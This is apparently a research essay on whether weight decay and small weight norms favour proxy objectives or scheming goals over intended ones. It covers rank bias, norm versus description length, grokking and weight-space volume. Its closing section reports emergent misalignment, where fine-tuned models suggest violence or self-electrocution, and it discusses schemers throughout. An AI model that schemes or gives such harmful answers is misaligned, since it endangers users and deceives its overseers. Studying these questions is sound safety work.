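A function with several outputs may need several chains of weights, one for each independent direction of variation that it passes from input to output. As depth increases, the weight norm depends less on the strength of each chain, as it did for the core feature and the shortcut, and more on the number of chains. A deep network can therefore favour a proxy because it leaves out something the designer cares about and so needs fewer chains.

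### From strength to number

Any linear map amounts to a rotation of the input, a stretch by its singular values along perpendicular directions and another rotation. Its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The first and last layers can absorb the rotations without adding to the norm, which leaves one chain of $L$ weights for each singular value $s_i$. As before, each chain costs $L s_i^{2/L}$, and no other arrangement of the weights does better. The formula that Jacot gives for a linear network with $L$ sufficiently wide layers is therefore

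$$R(A) = L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}.$$

Dividing by $L$ gives the average squared weight norm per layer. As $L$ grows, the exponent $2/L$ approaches zero, so each positive singular value contributes nearly 1 and each zero singular value contributes nothing.

| Singular value | Cost per layer, $L=2$ | $L=10$ | $L=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

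A very weak direction adds almost nothing to the squared weight norm of a two-layer network, but in a hundred-layer network it adds nearly as much as a direction ten thousand times stronger. The total squared norm divided by the number of layers, $L$, is then close to the rank.

### An order that depth reverses

Suppose a linear network receives three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the designer wants it to output $(a,\ 0.2b)$. Every training input has the form $(a,b,c) = t(1.2,\ 4.5,\ 1)$, where only $t$ varies, so the correct output is $t(1.2,\ 0.9)$. A proxy that ignores $a$ and $b$ and outputs $c(1.2,\ 0.9)$ gives the same answer on every training input.

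The intended map has singular values of 1 and 0.2, and the proxy has only one, 1.5. A third map, a blend, also fits. It estimates $t$ from all three inputs and multiplies the estimate by $(1.2,\ 0.9)$, and its only singular value is about 0.315.

| Layers | Intended map | Proxy | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 4.03 | 3.93 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 5.79 | 4.90 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 17.25 | 10.84 | 7.94 |

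The intended map has a lower weight norm than the proxy with two layers and a higher one with three or more, but the blend has a lower norm than both at every depth. Any map that fits the data must stretch the training direction by a factor of 0.315, so its largest singular value can't be smaller than that. On an input that breaks the training pattern, such as $(1.2,\ 0,\ 1)$, the intended map gives $(1.2,\ 0)$, the proxy gives $(1.2,\ 0.9)$ and the blend gives roughly $(0.13,\ 0.10)$. Even when the proxy has a lower norm than the intended map, weight decay wouldn't necessarily select the proxy, because the blend's norm is lower still.

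In other cases, no function that fits the training data has a lower weight norm than a low-rank proxy. Suppose a machine has two joysticks and two arms, and the designer wants each stick to move only the arm on its own side. Training tests one stick at a time and checks only the matching arm. The intended map has singular values of 1 and 1. A proxy that moves both arms whenever either stick moves has a single nonzero singular value of 2. In a two-layer network, both maps have a minimum squared weight norm of 4. With four layers, the minimum is 8 for the intended map and about 5.66 for the proxy. No map that passes the training test has a lower minimum than the proxy, though one that moves the unchecked arm in the opposite direction ties with it. If the designer had wanted the arms to move together, the preference for low rank would have helped.

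Checking the other arm would rule out this proxy, but training can remove a weak distinction even when it is present in the data. Suppose the inputs to the earlier map, with singular values 1 and 0.2, now vary equally in every direction. The loss is half the squared difference between the network's map and the intended one, and the penalty is 0.05 times the squared norm. When the sum of loss and penalty is minimised, a two-layer network reduces the singular values to 0.9 and 0.1. A four-layer network keeps the larger one at about 0.89 but reduces the smaller one to zero, as it does with any singular value below about 0.51. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) describes the general pattern that deeper factorisations shrink singular values more aggressively. A deep network could therefore lose a distinction that rarely affects the training loss, even if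 it matters a great deal to the designer.

### Two ranks for nonlinear functions

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies a different linear map, plus a constant, in each. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, which gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian rank of a function is the highest rank this matrix has at any input.

The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest number $k$ such that the function splits into two continuous parts, one that reduces the input to $k$ numbers and one that computes the outputs from those numbers. It can differ from the Jacobian rank. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) gives the example of a function that copies points on a circle. From any point one can move only forwards or backwards along the circle, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But no continuous function can assign a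 different number to every point on a circle, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

Jacot's 2022 paper proves that, on a bounded set of inputs,

$$\text{Jacobian rank} \;\le\; \lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{R(f)}{L} \;\le\; \text{bottleneck rank}.$$

The upper bound comes from building a network whose first few layers reduce the input to $k$ numbers and whose last few compute the outputs. The layers between copy the $k$ numbers unchanged, and each adds $k$ to the squared weight norm. As the network gets deeper, these copying layers dominate the total. The lower bound uses the fact that, for any given input, each ReLU either passes its signal on or blocks it, so the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with some rows set to zero. The linear formula then limits how small the norms of the weight matrices can be.

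Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. The two ranks agree for any function that is linear apart from invertible transformations of its input and output. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) gives an explicit cost at finite depth for a simpler architecture, in which one layer is ReLU and the rest are linear. This cost includes a sum of powers of singular values like the one above, and it favours functions that depend on the input only through one or a few weighted sums.

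The limit alone doesn't determine which function is cheaper in a network of ordinary depth. The cost of the first and last few layers also counts, and it can be larger for the function of lower rank. If the intended function costs about $2L + 40$ and the proxy about $L + 60$, the intended function is cheaper up to 20 layers and the proxy beyond that. Jacot's follow-up calculates this correction for linear networks:

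$$R(A) \approx L\cdot\text{rank} + 2\log(\text{product of the non-zero singular values}).$$

In the three-input example, this gives about $2L - 3.2$ for the intended map and $L + 0.8$ for the proxy. At ten layers these are 16.8 and 10.8, close to the exact values of 17.25 and 10.84. Nonlinear functions have no such formula, but the correction still limits how steep the function can be. Among functions of equal rank, the penalty therefore tends to favour the smoother one.

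### Underestimating the rank

A nonlinear function of rank one can fit any finite training set. It maps each training input to its own point on a line, then maps the line to a curve that passes through the required outputs in the same order. In a network with $L$ layers, this requires a squared weight norm of at most $L + C_N$, where $C_N$ depends on the training examples but not on the depth. A function of rank four requires roughly $4L$. With enough layers, the lowest-norm solution is therefore approximately rank one, whatever the rank of the function that produced the data.

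The approximation can be very close. Per layer, the largest singular value of the Jacobian contributes at least as much as the second largest, so the second can contribute at most half of $1 + C_N/L$. With 100 layers and $C_N = 20$, that half is 0.6, which limits the second singular value to $0.6^{50}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-12}$. A small change in the input could then move the output noticeably in only one direction.

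Such a function needs a larger weight norm as the dataset grows. Its path has to pass through every training output, and the shortest path through $N$ outputs scattered over $k$ dimensions grows in proportion to $N^{1-1/k}$. In two dimensions, a hundred times as many examples make the path ten times as long. The inputs still lie in the same bounded region, so the function has to become steeper, which requires larger weights. The true function needs a squared weight norm of at most $kL + C$, however many examples there are. Jacot therefore expects the lowest-norm solution to have the true rank over a range of intermediate depths, and this range widens as the dataset grows.

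When the true rank is two, the guaranteed extra weight penalty for a rank-one fit grows only like $\log N$ in the number of examples $N$, which is about 7 for a thousand examples and 14 for a million. The rank-one fit also lowers the penalty by about 1 per layer, so the number of examples needed to make its total penalty the larger one may grow exponentially with depth.

Jacot never saw gradient descent find a solution that fitted the data with too low a rank, even in very deep networks. One experiment used 13 layers and 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, and the middle layers ended up with about four dimensions. In the 2023 experiments the true rank was 2. Deeper networks generally reached lower ranks, but beyond 25 layers training failed and the weights collapsed to zero. Some solutions had too low a rank but didn't fit the data, and solutions with too high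 a rank were common.

Jacot suggests that gradient descent avoids rank-one fits partly because they are narrow minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss sharply. Training with a large step size can't settle in a very narrow minimum. The 2023 paper proves that rank-one fits become narrow as the dataset grows, provided their norm isn't too far above the smallest possible, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for ranks between one and the true rank.

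This is reassuring only if the training data varies in all the ways that matter, because a lower-rank function needs a steep path only when the outputs are scattered over $k$ dimensions. In the three-input example, the outputs all lie on one line, so the proxy and the blend fit them without any steep path, and would still do so if more examples of the same kind were added. The original coin levels have the same weakness.

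### Networks with skip connections

In Jacot's theory, most of the weight norm comes from copying $k$ numbers from layer to layer. Many modern networks, including transformers, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Such a network copies everything when the weights in its layers are zero, so copying adds nothing to the weight norm. This might seem to remove the advantage of low rank.

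Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, finds that some of the advantage remains. ResNets are networks with skip connections, and they also have input and output matrices that the skip connections don't bypass. A network can make these matrices small if the layers between them amplify the signal, and amplifying each direction costs something. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty on the layers relative to the penalty on the two matrices. For an infinitely deep linear ResNet with two weight matrices in each block, the cost of a singular value $s$ is

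$$\begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \le \lambda,\\[2pt] \lambda\,\bigl(1+\log(s/\lambda)\bigr) & \text{if } s > \lambda.\end{cases}$$

The total is the sum of the singular values when $\lambda$ is large, as in a two-layer network, and is nearly proportional to the rank when $\lambda$ is close to zero. In the example, the intended map has singular values 1 and 0.2, and the proxy has a single singular value of 1.5. The intended map has the lower total only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.49.

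Ordinary weight decay with the same strength everywhere corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. The intended map then has a penalty of 1.2 and the proxy 1.41, and Boix-Adsera's formula for finite networks gives the intended map the lower penalty at every depth. Skip connections therefore undo the reversal, but this result depends on scale. If the designer wants outputs ten times as large, the penalties become 5.00 for the intended map and 3.71 for the proxy, so the proxy again has the lower penalty.

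For nonlinear ResNets, Boix-Adsera proves bounds like Jacot's, with the Jacobian rank as the lower bound and the bottleneck rank as the upper bound, but only as $\lambda$ approaches zero. These bounds don't establish how strongly a transformer with uniform weight decay would favour low rank.

Depth also changes how large the weights must be to compute a mixture of two functions. In a four-layer linear network, passing only the first of two inputs to its own output requires a sum of squared weights of at least 4, and so does passing only the second. Passing both at half strength requires at least 5.66. With two layers, the minimum is 2 for all three maps. Ongie and Parhi prove that in ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, a mixture of two functions with the same minimum norm can likewise require a larger norm than either. A shallow network might reduce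 its norm by computing some of the intended function and some of the proxy, while a deep one might reduce it more by computing only one.

Limited evidence from trained networks is consistent with a link between weight decay and low rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained plain layered networks on a regression dataset with weight decay of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. The network's features lined up with its weights only at 0.001. The paper takes this alignment to imply a low-rank bias in the weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the theoretical results connecting weight decay to rank come from idealised settings.

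Low rank can also help a network generalise. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) proves bounds in which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the rank of the weight matrices. These bounds apply to new examples of the same kind as the training data. "Go right" would generalise well in this sense, because it works on every new level with the coin at the right-hand end.

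### The rank of an objective

A function has low rank when it ignores many differences between inputs. Jacot describes this as learning symmetries, and underestimating the rank as learning spurious ones. If the designer wants the agent to reach the coin, an agent that always goes right has learned a spurious symmetry, because it ignores the coin's position. Reaching the coin requires responding to its position, and may therefore require a higher rank.

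But an intended function can have many real symmetries. Jacot trained a 25-layer network to predict how a loss would change during gradient descent from a starting point with many coordinates. Rotating the starting point about a certain axis barely affected the answer, so two numbers were enough, the position along the axis and the distance from it. The network's middle layers kept two dimensions and represented points that differed only by a rotation almost identically, so the preference for low rank worked in the designer's favour.

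Jacot found that deep autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, removed noise from images of handwritten digits by moving unfamiliar inputs back towards the kind of data they had seen in training. This is useful if the unfamiliar part is noise, but if it is the first sign of a thief tampering with a camera, the same behaviour would erase the distinction the designer most needs.

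Rank can't distinguish between objectives that each only assign a score to an outcome. A function's rank can't exceed its number of outputs, so any score that varies has rank one, whether it counts paperclips or reflects everything people value. In Jacot's construction, a deep network would compute the score in some of its layers and copy that one number through the rest. Either score would then require a squared weight norm of about $L$ plus the amount needed to compute it. The complexity of human values would increase only the second term, which needn't grow with depth.

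A policy usually has more outputs than a score, and its rank can depend on its goal. In the earlier linear network that already reports coins, adding an output that moves the agent towards them leaves the rank at one. With $L$ layers, the added cost is

$$L\,(2^{1/L} - 1).$$

The norm added by going for the coin falls from 0.83 with two layers to 0.72 with ten, and never drops below about 0.69. Going for the wall, which the network doesn't report, raises the rank and adds $L$, the number of layers, to the norm. With ten layers, going for the wall therefore adds about fourteen times as much norm as going for the coin.

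In a deep network without skip connections, a complicated goal can add less weight norm than a simple one if the complicated goal uses distinctions that the outputs already need and the simple one requires a new distinction. This could favour the intended objective in a system that already has to report on the things its designer cares about, but a proxy based on the same reports would benefit equally. Nobody seems to have measured the rank of an intended goal or a proxy in a trained agent, so it isn't known which usually requires more directions.

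## Whether a small norm means a short description

Hubinger's argument that schemers have the simplest goals applies to weight decay only if functions with short descriptions also have small weight norms. Low rank doesn't guarantee this. "Multiply by a million" and "multiply by 0.7391846" both have rank one, but in a two-weight network the first needs a much larger norm, even though its description is shorter.

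More layers remove most of the difference. A chain of 28 weights can multiply by a million with a squared norm of about 75 instead of 2,000,000. It can multiply by 0.7391846 with a squared norm of about 27, so the shorter description still has the larger norm. Limited precision also brings the norm closer to description length. If every weight must be a multiple of 0.1, no chain of small weights multiplies by exactly 0.7391846, so the network has to build the number from extra weights, much as we write it digit by digit.

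### Turning weights into programs and back

Musat proves a precise version of this for looped transformers, which apply the same layers again and again. Looping lets a network run for as long as a computation needs, so it can carry out any program. (An ordinary transformer can get the same power by writing out intermediate text and reading it back.) Every weight is a multiple of some fixed step $\delta$ and can't exceed a fixed maximum. Let $K(f)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Then

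$$\min_{w\,:\,f_w = f} \frac{\|w\|^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Let $N$ be the squared norm divided by $\delta^2$. Each non-zero weight has absolute value at least $\delta$, so the network has at most $N$ of them. Deleting the neurons that receive no input leaves tables of weights with at most about $N$ rows and $N$ columns, so recording a weight's column takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Recording the number of weights in each row and the weights' values adds only a number of bits proportional to $N$, and a fixed piece of code can simulate the network from this data. The program has about $N\log_2 N$ bits, so a network with a very small norm can't compute a function that needs a long program.

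The other half turns a program into a network. A weight of size $\delta$ carries most of its information in its position rather than its value. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a single non-zero weight can be in any of a million places, so its position encodes about 20 bits. Musat stores an $n$-bit program in the positions of about $n/\log_2 n$ non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty table. A small circuit with a row pointer and a column pointer steps through the table and copies the program into the network's working memory. Another set of weights, the same for every program, then runs it. The two halves give the same leading term, which is why the theorem is so tight.

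However, the agreement improves slowly as the program gets longer. For a program of a billion bits, $n/\log_2 n$ is about 33 million, but by the construction's formula, the table needs about 97 million non-zero weights. The circuit that reads the table adds roughly 10 million to the squared norm, mostly from weights of size 1. If $\delta$ is 0.1, that is about ten times as much as the stored program adds. A more efficient construction might come closer at this size, but the theorem guarantees a close match only in the limit.

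### A hundred bits in a billion

Hubinger compares systems with the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so their programs would be nearly the same length. Suppose the shortest program for an aligned system is 1,000,000,100 bits long and the shortest for a schemer is 1,000,000,000. The leading term, $K/\log_2 K$, is about 33 million for both and differs by about 3.2.

The theorem is too imprecise to determine which system has the lower norm when the difference is that small. Its lower bound leaves out a term proportional to $N$, which amounts to tens of millions of bits here, and the construction for the upper bound overshoots by a factor of about three. Larger programs don't help, because the theorem controls only the ratio of the two sides, and a gap of 100 bits affects that ratio less as the programs grow. Hubinger left open whether the schemer's advantage was 10 bits or 10,000,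 but even 10,000 bits would change the leading term by only about 320.

The theorem could separate two functions if both needed long enough programs and one program was several times as long as the other. That might apply to a system that understands the world and one that doesn't, but it is hard to see how it would apply to two systems that differ only in a pointer. Changing the programming language could also add more than 100 bits to one program but not to the other.

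Musat also proves a result about training with a norm penalty, which has the same limitation. A function's total description length is the length of its shortest program plus the number of bits needed to describe the training data given the function. If the strength of the penalty suits the complexity of the task, the function with the lowest penalised loss has a total close to the smallest possible, in the sense that their ratio approaches 1. This still allows the total to be 100 bits longer than necessary, so even perfect minimisation could select the proxy when the intended function is shorter, or the other way round.

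### Counting operations instead of bits

For networks without loops, Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, measures simplicity by the size of a circuit, the number of AND, OR and NOT operations needed to compute a function to a given accuracy. He relates this to a measure of the weights in a ResNet that multiplies the size of each weight by its effect on the output. A simplified form of the measure is

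$$\sum_i |w_i| \times \left(\text{typical size of } \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right).$$

In the two-weight network $y = uvx$ with inputs of typical size 1, this gives $|u||v| + |v||u| = 2|uv|$. The weight pairs $(1, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ both get a value of 8, although their squared norms are 17 and 8.

Pruning links the measure to circuits. If the measure is small, one can delete most of the weights at random, enlarge the rest to compensate, and change the output very little, which leaves a small circuit. In the other direction, Jacot assembles circuits into a ResNet for which the measure is small. The two bounds don't quite match, and translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square its size. Ignoring constants, minimising the measure might return a circuit with a million operations when a thousand would do. The difference in size between a proxy's circuit and the intended objective's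 could easily fall within that margin.

Plain weight decay doesn't minimise this measure. Jacot chose this measure partly because the squared norm of a deep network behaves like a rank, which is a poor guide to how many operations a function needs. Circuit size also differs from description length. "Repeat this step a million times" is a short program, but a circuit for it needs a million copies of the step's operations. A schemer that works out the training objective again in every episode might have a short description and a large circuit.

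### A network that counts perfectly

A function's smallest norm can be modest even when a particular network that computes it correctly has a very large one. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such a network by hand. The task is to predict strings from the language $a^nb^n$, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. Their network is an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a small memory. It handles every $n$ correctly by adding 1 to a counter for each a, subtracting 1 for each b, and predicting the end of the string when the counter returns to zero.

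Units called gates control the memory, and a slightly closed gate loses a little of the count at each step. Lan and colleagues kept the gates open with large weights, mostly of size 127. The weights they list for the gates and the counter have a squared norm of about 403,000.

Lan and colleagues compared this perfect network with the best one they could train in 3,360 configurations. The trained network had seen strings with up to 21 a's. It handled strings with up to 72 correctly but failed on longer ones. On the training strings, though, the two networks predicted about equally well, each with a loss of 0.358. Lan and colleagues then searched the weights around each network for the lowest total of loss and L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the lowest total was about 37,200 near the perfect network and 42.3 near the trained one.

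Nearly all of that gap is weight norm, and the training data barely offsets it. Each training string had a 30% chance of stopping at each step, so only about one in 200 billion would have 73 or more a's. The imperfect counter is a proxy in the same sense as "go right", and it has a much smaller norm in this comparison.

However, neither network was designed or trained to minimize its norm. Lan and colleagues chose 127 because it is the largest number that fits into seven bits, which keeps the description short. Replacing 127 with 20 throughout would still open the gates so far that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to fully open, and it would divide the squared norm of these weights by about 40. At a penalty strength of 0.1, they would then add about 1,000 to the loss, which is still well above 42.3. Perfect counting may therefore need larger weights in this architecture, unless a very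 different design could use smaller ones. The trained network also had no norm penalty during training, so the experiment shows how an L2 penalty would rank the two networks, but not which one training with that penalty would produce.

When Lan and colleagues instead penalised the number of bits needed to write down the weights, the order reversed. The perfect network scored about 3,920 and the trained one about 5,880.

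### Starting from the right answer

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from networks that already solved the task, which ruled out the possibility that training fails to find the perfect network. They used six small languages, including $a^nb^n$, correctly matched brackets, nested sums and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". A genetic search then made random changes to the networks and kept the ones with the lowest training loss plus penalty.

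The table gives results for four of the languages when the search could change both the weights and the architecture. Each figure is the test gap, the percentage by which the final network's test loss exceeded the lowest possible loss. L1 penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values.

| Language | Description-length penalty | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
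| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The poor results in the L2 column came mostly from overfitting the training data. With two kinds of bracket, the L2 network's training loss ended 5.9% below that of the true rule, which is possible only by exploiting accidents in the sample. Networks with no penalty did the same, and their test gaps were larger on three of these four languages. Even those networks were somewhat regularised, because their description length was limited to three times that of the starting network. In these searches the L2 penalty failed to prevent overfitting, which is a different fault from preferring a wrong rule because its weights are smaller.

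Abudy and colleagues also ran ordinary gradient descent from the perfect weights on three of the languages, and here the norm does seem to be responsible for the worse test results. With an L2 penalty of strength 1, the network for one kind of bracket ended with a training loss 1.2% above the optimum, and its test gap rose from 0.8% to 4.4%, compared with 1.0% without a penalty. The penalised network got worse on both training and test data, so better training fit can't explain the change. The pattern was similar for $a^nb^nc^n$, with a test gap of 2.1% under L2 and 0.1% without a penalty. A weaker penalty might have done less harm. Gradient descent can't use the description-length penalty, which jumps as the weights change, so they couldn't run the same comparison for it.

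The description-length penalty also led to errors. On the task with two kinds of bracket, the search replaced the starting network with one that was 252 bits shorter and fitted the training data about 9 bits worse. This was a clear improvement under the penalty, but the test gap rose from zero to 2.0%. For toy English, the search chose a shorter network that gave at least one valid continuation a probability of zero. Hubinger worries that a shorter, slightly wrong objective could win in this way, and measuring description length directly doesn't prevent it.

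### What a small weight can hide

Abudy and colleagues argue that norm penalties miss complexity because a small number can contain a lot of information. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes longer to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 instead of 1/10). In the extreme case, a network could store its entire training set in the digits of one weight, adding less than 1 to the squared norm. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably never find such weights, though a better search method might.

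Musat assumes constant precision, which limits how much information each weight can hold. If weights run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, each has 201 possible values and holds less than 8 bits. To store more information, a network needs more non-zero weights, and each of them adds at least 0.0001 to the squared norm. This is why a small norm implies a short program, and the argument fails if weights have unlimited precision.

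Musat justifies the assumption by noting that real hardware also stores weights with limited precision. But the usual number formats space their values more finely near zero, so a tiny weight can hold about as much information as a large one, and the smallest possible non-zero weight adds practically nothing to the norm. The theorem's lower bound still holds with that smallest weight as $\delta$, but it is then far too weak to be very informative about a trained network.

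The theorem and the experiments are compatible because the theorem concerns the best network of any size for a function with a very long program, while the experiments use particular, hand-designed networks for functions with very short programs. Searching for the smallest-norm network that counts perfectly would be a much fairer test, but nobody seems to have done it.

### When the general rule needs less norm

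In grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later, the intended function seems to have the smaller norm. The usual task is modular addition. With a modulus of 97 there are 9,409 pairs of numbers, and a table of answers for 40% of them takes about 25,000 bits, whereas the general rule fits in a line or two of code. If norm tracks description length at all, it should do so in this task.

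*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* calls a circuit more efficient if it produces equally large scores with a smaller weight norm. A circuit that has learned the general rule already gets new training examples right, so it needs no new weights for them and its efficiency doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit gets most new examples wrong and has to add weights for each of them. Memorising should therefore need the smaller norm when there are few examples, and the general rule should need the smaller norm above some critical dataset size. Exceptions to a shortcut similarly add to the norm of a linear classifier.

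The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. The researchers took a network that had generalised and continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. Its test accuracy collapsed as it went back to memorising, which they call ungrokking. Near the critical size, where the memorising and generalising circuits are about equally efficient, a network's test accuracy improved late in training but only partially, to 83% in one run. The theory also implies that the critical size shouldn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, since the strength multiplies both circuits' norms equally.

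Unlike a table of memorised answers, a proxy like "go right" doesn't need a larger norm as the number of ordinary coin levels grows. By the paper's reasoning, there is then no critical dataset size at which the intended function replaces it. Only levels with the coin somewhere else would increase the norm the proxy needs. Grokking is good evidence that a small norm favours rules over memorised answers, but much weaker evidence about which of two rules a small norm favours.

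### Later evidence from grokking

Later measurements mostly show that the norm falls as a network generalises under weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had finished memorising. The speed at which the norm fell predicted the length of the delay, but the norm at the end of memorising didn't. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width had similar average weight sizes when they generalised, with a spread of about 15%.

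In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested these correlations by intervening on the norm. They recorded the length of the weight vector (the square root of the squared norm) at which a network normally generalised, then held the length at various multiples of that value throughout training. The networks still generalised. Within 15% of the usual value, each 10% increase in length roughly doubled the time this took. So a small norm speeds up generalisation in these networks but isn't required for it.

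The effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, an operation in most transformers that rescales activations to a standard size. Weights that feed into it can shrink without changing the network's output, so the network's total norm is a poor guide to the function it computes.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay can generalise while their norm grows, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. The result shows that generalising doesn't require a falling norm. But without weight decay, training keeps raising the scores to make the network more confident, and this enlarges the weights whichever circuit produces the scores. The efficiency account compares two circuits that produce equal scores, so a growing norm during one run doesn't show that the general rule is less efficient.

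Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) raise a more serious difficulty in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. They replaced the squared norm with other penalties, such as L1, and still saw grokking on modular addition, while the squared norm went up. They also studied a linear task in which the true rule uses only a few of many inputs, so it is short to describe. A single-layer network with an L2 penalty doesn't find this rule, whatever the size of its initial weights, because the squared norm is lower when many inputs each contribute a little. With an L1 penalty, the network does find it, given enough examples. So does a deeper linear network trained by gradient descent with no explicit penalty. Whether a small norm means a short description here depends on the number of layers, as it did for "multiply by a million".

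### The smallest norm and the largest volume

Byrnes's argument about leftover memory and the random-weight experiments that Hubinger cites depend on a third quantity, volume, which is the share of all weight settings that compute a given function. A function that constrains fewer weights can have a far larger volume than another function, even if its norm is also larger.

Suppose one draws every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One function needs a single weight between 1.9 and 2.1 and leaves the others free. A second function needs ten weights within 0.1 of zero. The minimum squared norm is about 3.6 for the first function and 0 for the second, but a random draw produces the first about 1% of the time and the second about once in 100 billion draws.

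Volume and description length can also conflict. A 100-by-100 matrix generally takes 10,000 numbers to write down, but only about 200 if its rank is one. Yet a matrix whose entries are drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of having rank one.

Musat briefly considers whether his equivalence between norm and program length extends to random sampling, so that drawing small weights at random would be like drawing short programs at random. He gives a partial negative answer for looped networks that grow without limit, with every weight drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights does too, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network drawn produces no output for any input.

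Making the probability of a function fall by a fixed factor for each unit of its minimum norm doesn't work either. With norm measured in units of $\delta^2$, a norm of $N$ corresponds to programs of about $N\log_2 N$ bits, and so to as many as

$$2^{N\log_2 N} = N^N$$

different functions. This number eventually grows faster than any fixed factor can shrink, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

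The result is partial because Musat leaves open whether networks with many non-zero weights might still compute sensible functions in sensible proportions. He notes that Mingard and colleagues reached more positive findings for networks without loops. But even if weight decay reliably led to the smallest norm, and the smallest norm belonged to the shortest program, it wouldn't follow that short programs take up the most volume in weight space. Anyone who argues that schemers are likely because so many weight settings produce them needs separate evidence about volume.

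## Measured norms in fine-tuned language models

One experiment compares the weight norms of a narrow behaviour and a broad one in a language model with 14 billion weights. It follows up on a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and telling users to electrocute themselves. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same sort of flawed code as material for a security course.

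*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the training domain, caused by fine-tuning and not by a loss of capability.

The coding examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", and the model seems to have learned something closer to the second. As with the coin and the right-hand wall, the question is which rule has the lower weight norm, but in this case researchers have measured norms.

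### Forcing a model to stay narrow

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to teach a model the narrow rule alone, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, about 40% of the model's answers to eight open-ended general questions were misaligned, and about 60% of its answers to medical questions gave bad advice. Another language model graded the answers.

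Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. At one twelfth, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the narrow task.

What worked was a penalty on changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. During training, the researchers minimised

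$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} \;+\; \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the chat model on other subjects},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A weaker penalty could produce a model that only looked narrow. Its general misalignment was zero at first but appeared when the researchers scaled up the learned weights, so they studied models for which this didn't happen.

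They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small addition, called an adapter, at layer 24 of the model's 48. They repeated the comparison with three adapters: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the activations for every question. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix from $W_0$ to $W_0 + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product has low rank.

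### Lower loss from a smaller change

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions by multiplying each set of learned weights by a range of factors and recording the training loss at each resulting norm. They call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small norm. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow solution did. Its lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

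These two results also imply that, wherever the general solution's best norm is smaller than the narrow solution's, the general solution reaches the narrow solution's best loss at a smaller norm. When the factor is zero, the adapter does nothing, so both solutions start from the chat model's loss. As the general solution's norm grows, its loss falls to a minimum below the narrow solution's best loss, so the loss must pass that value before the general solution reaches its own best norm.

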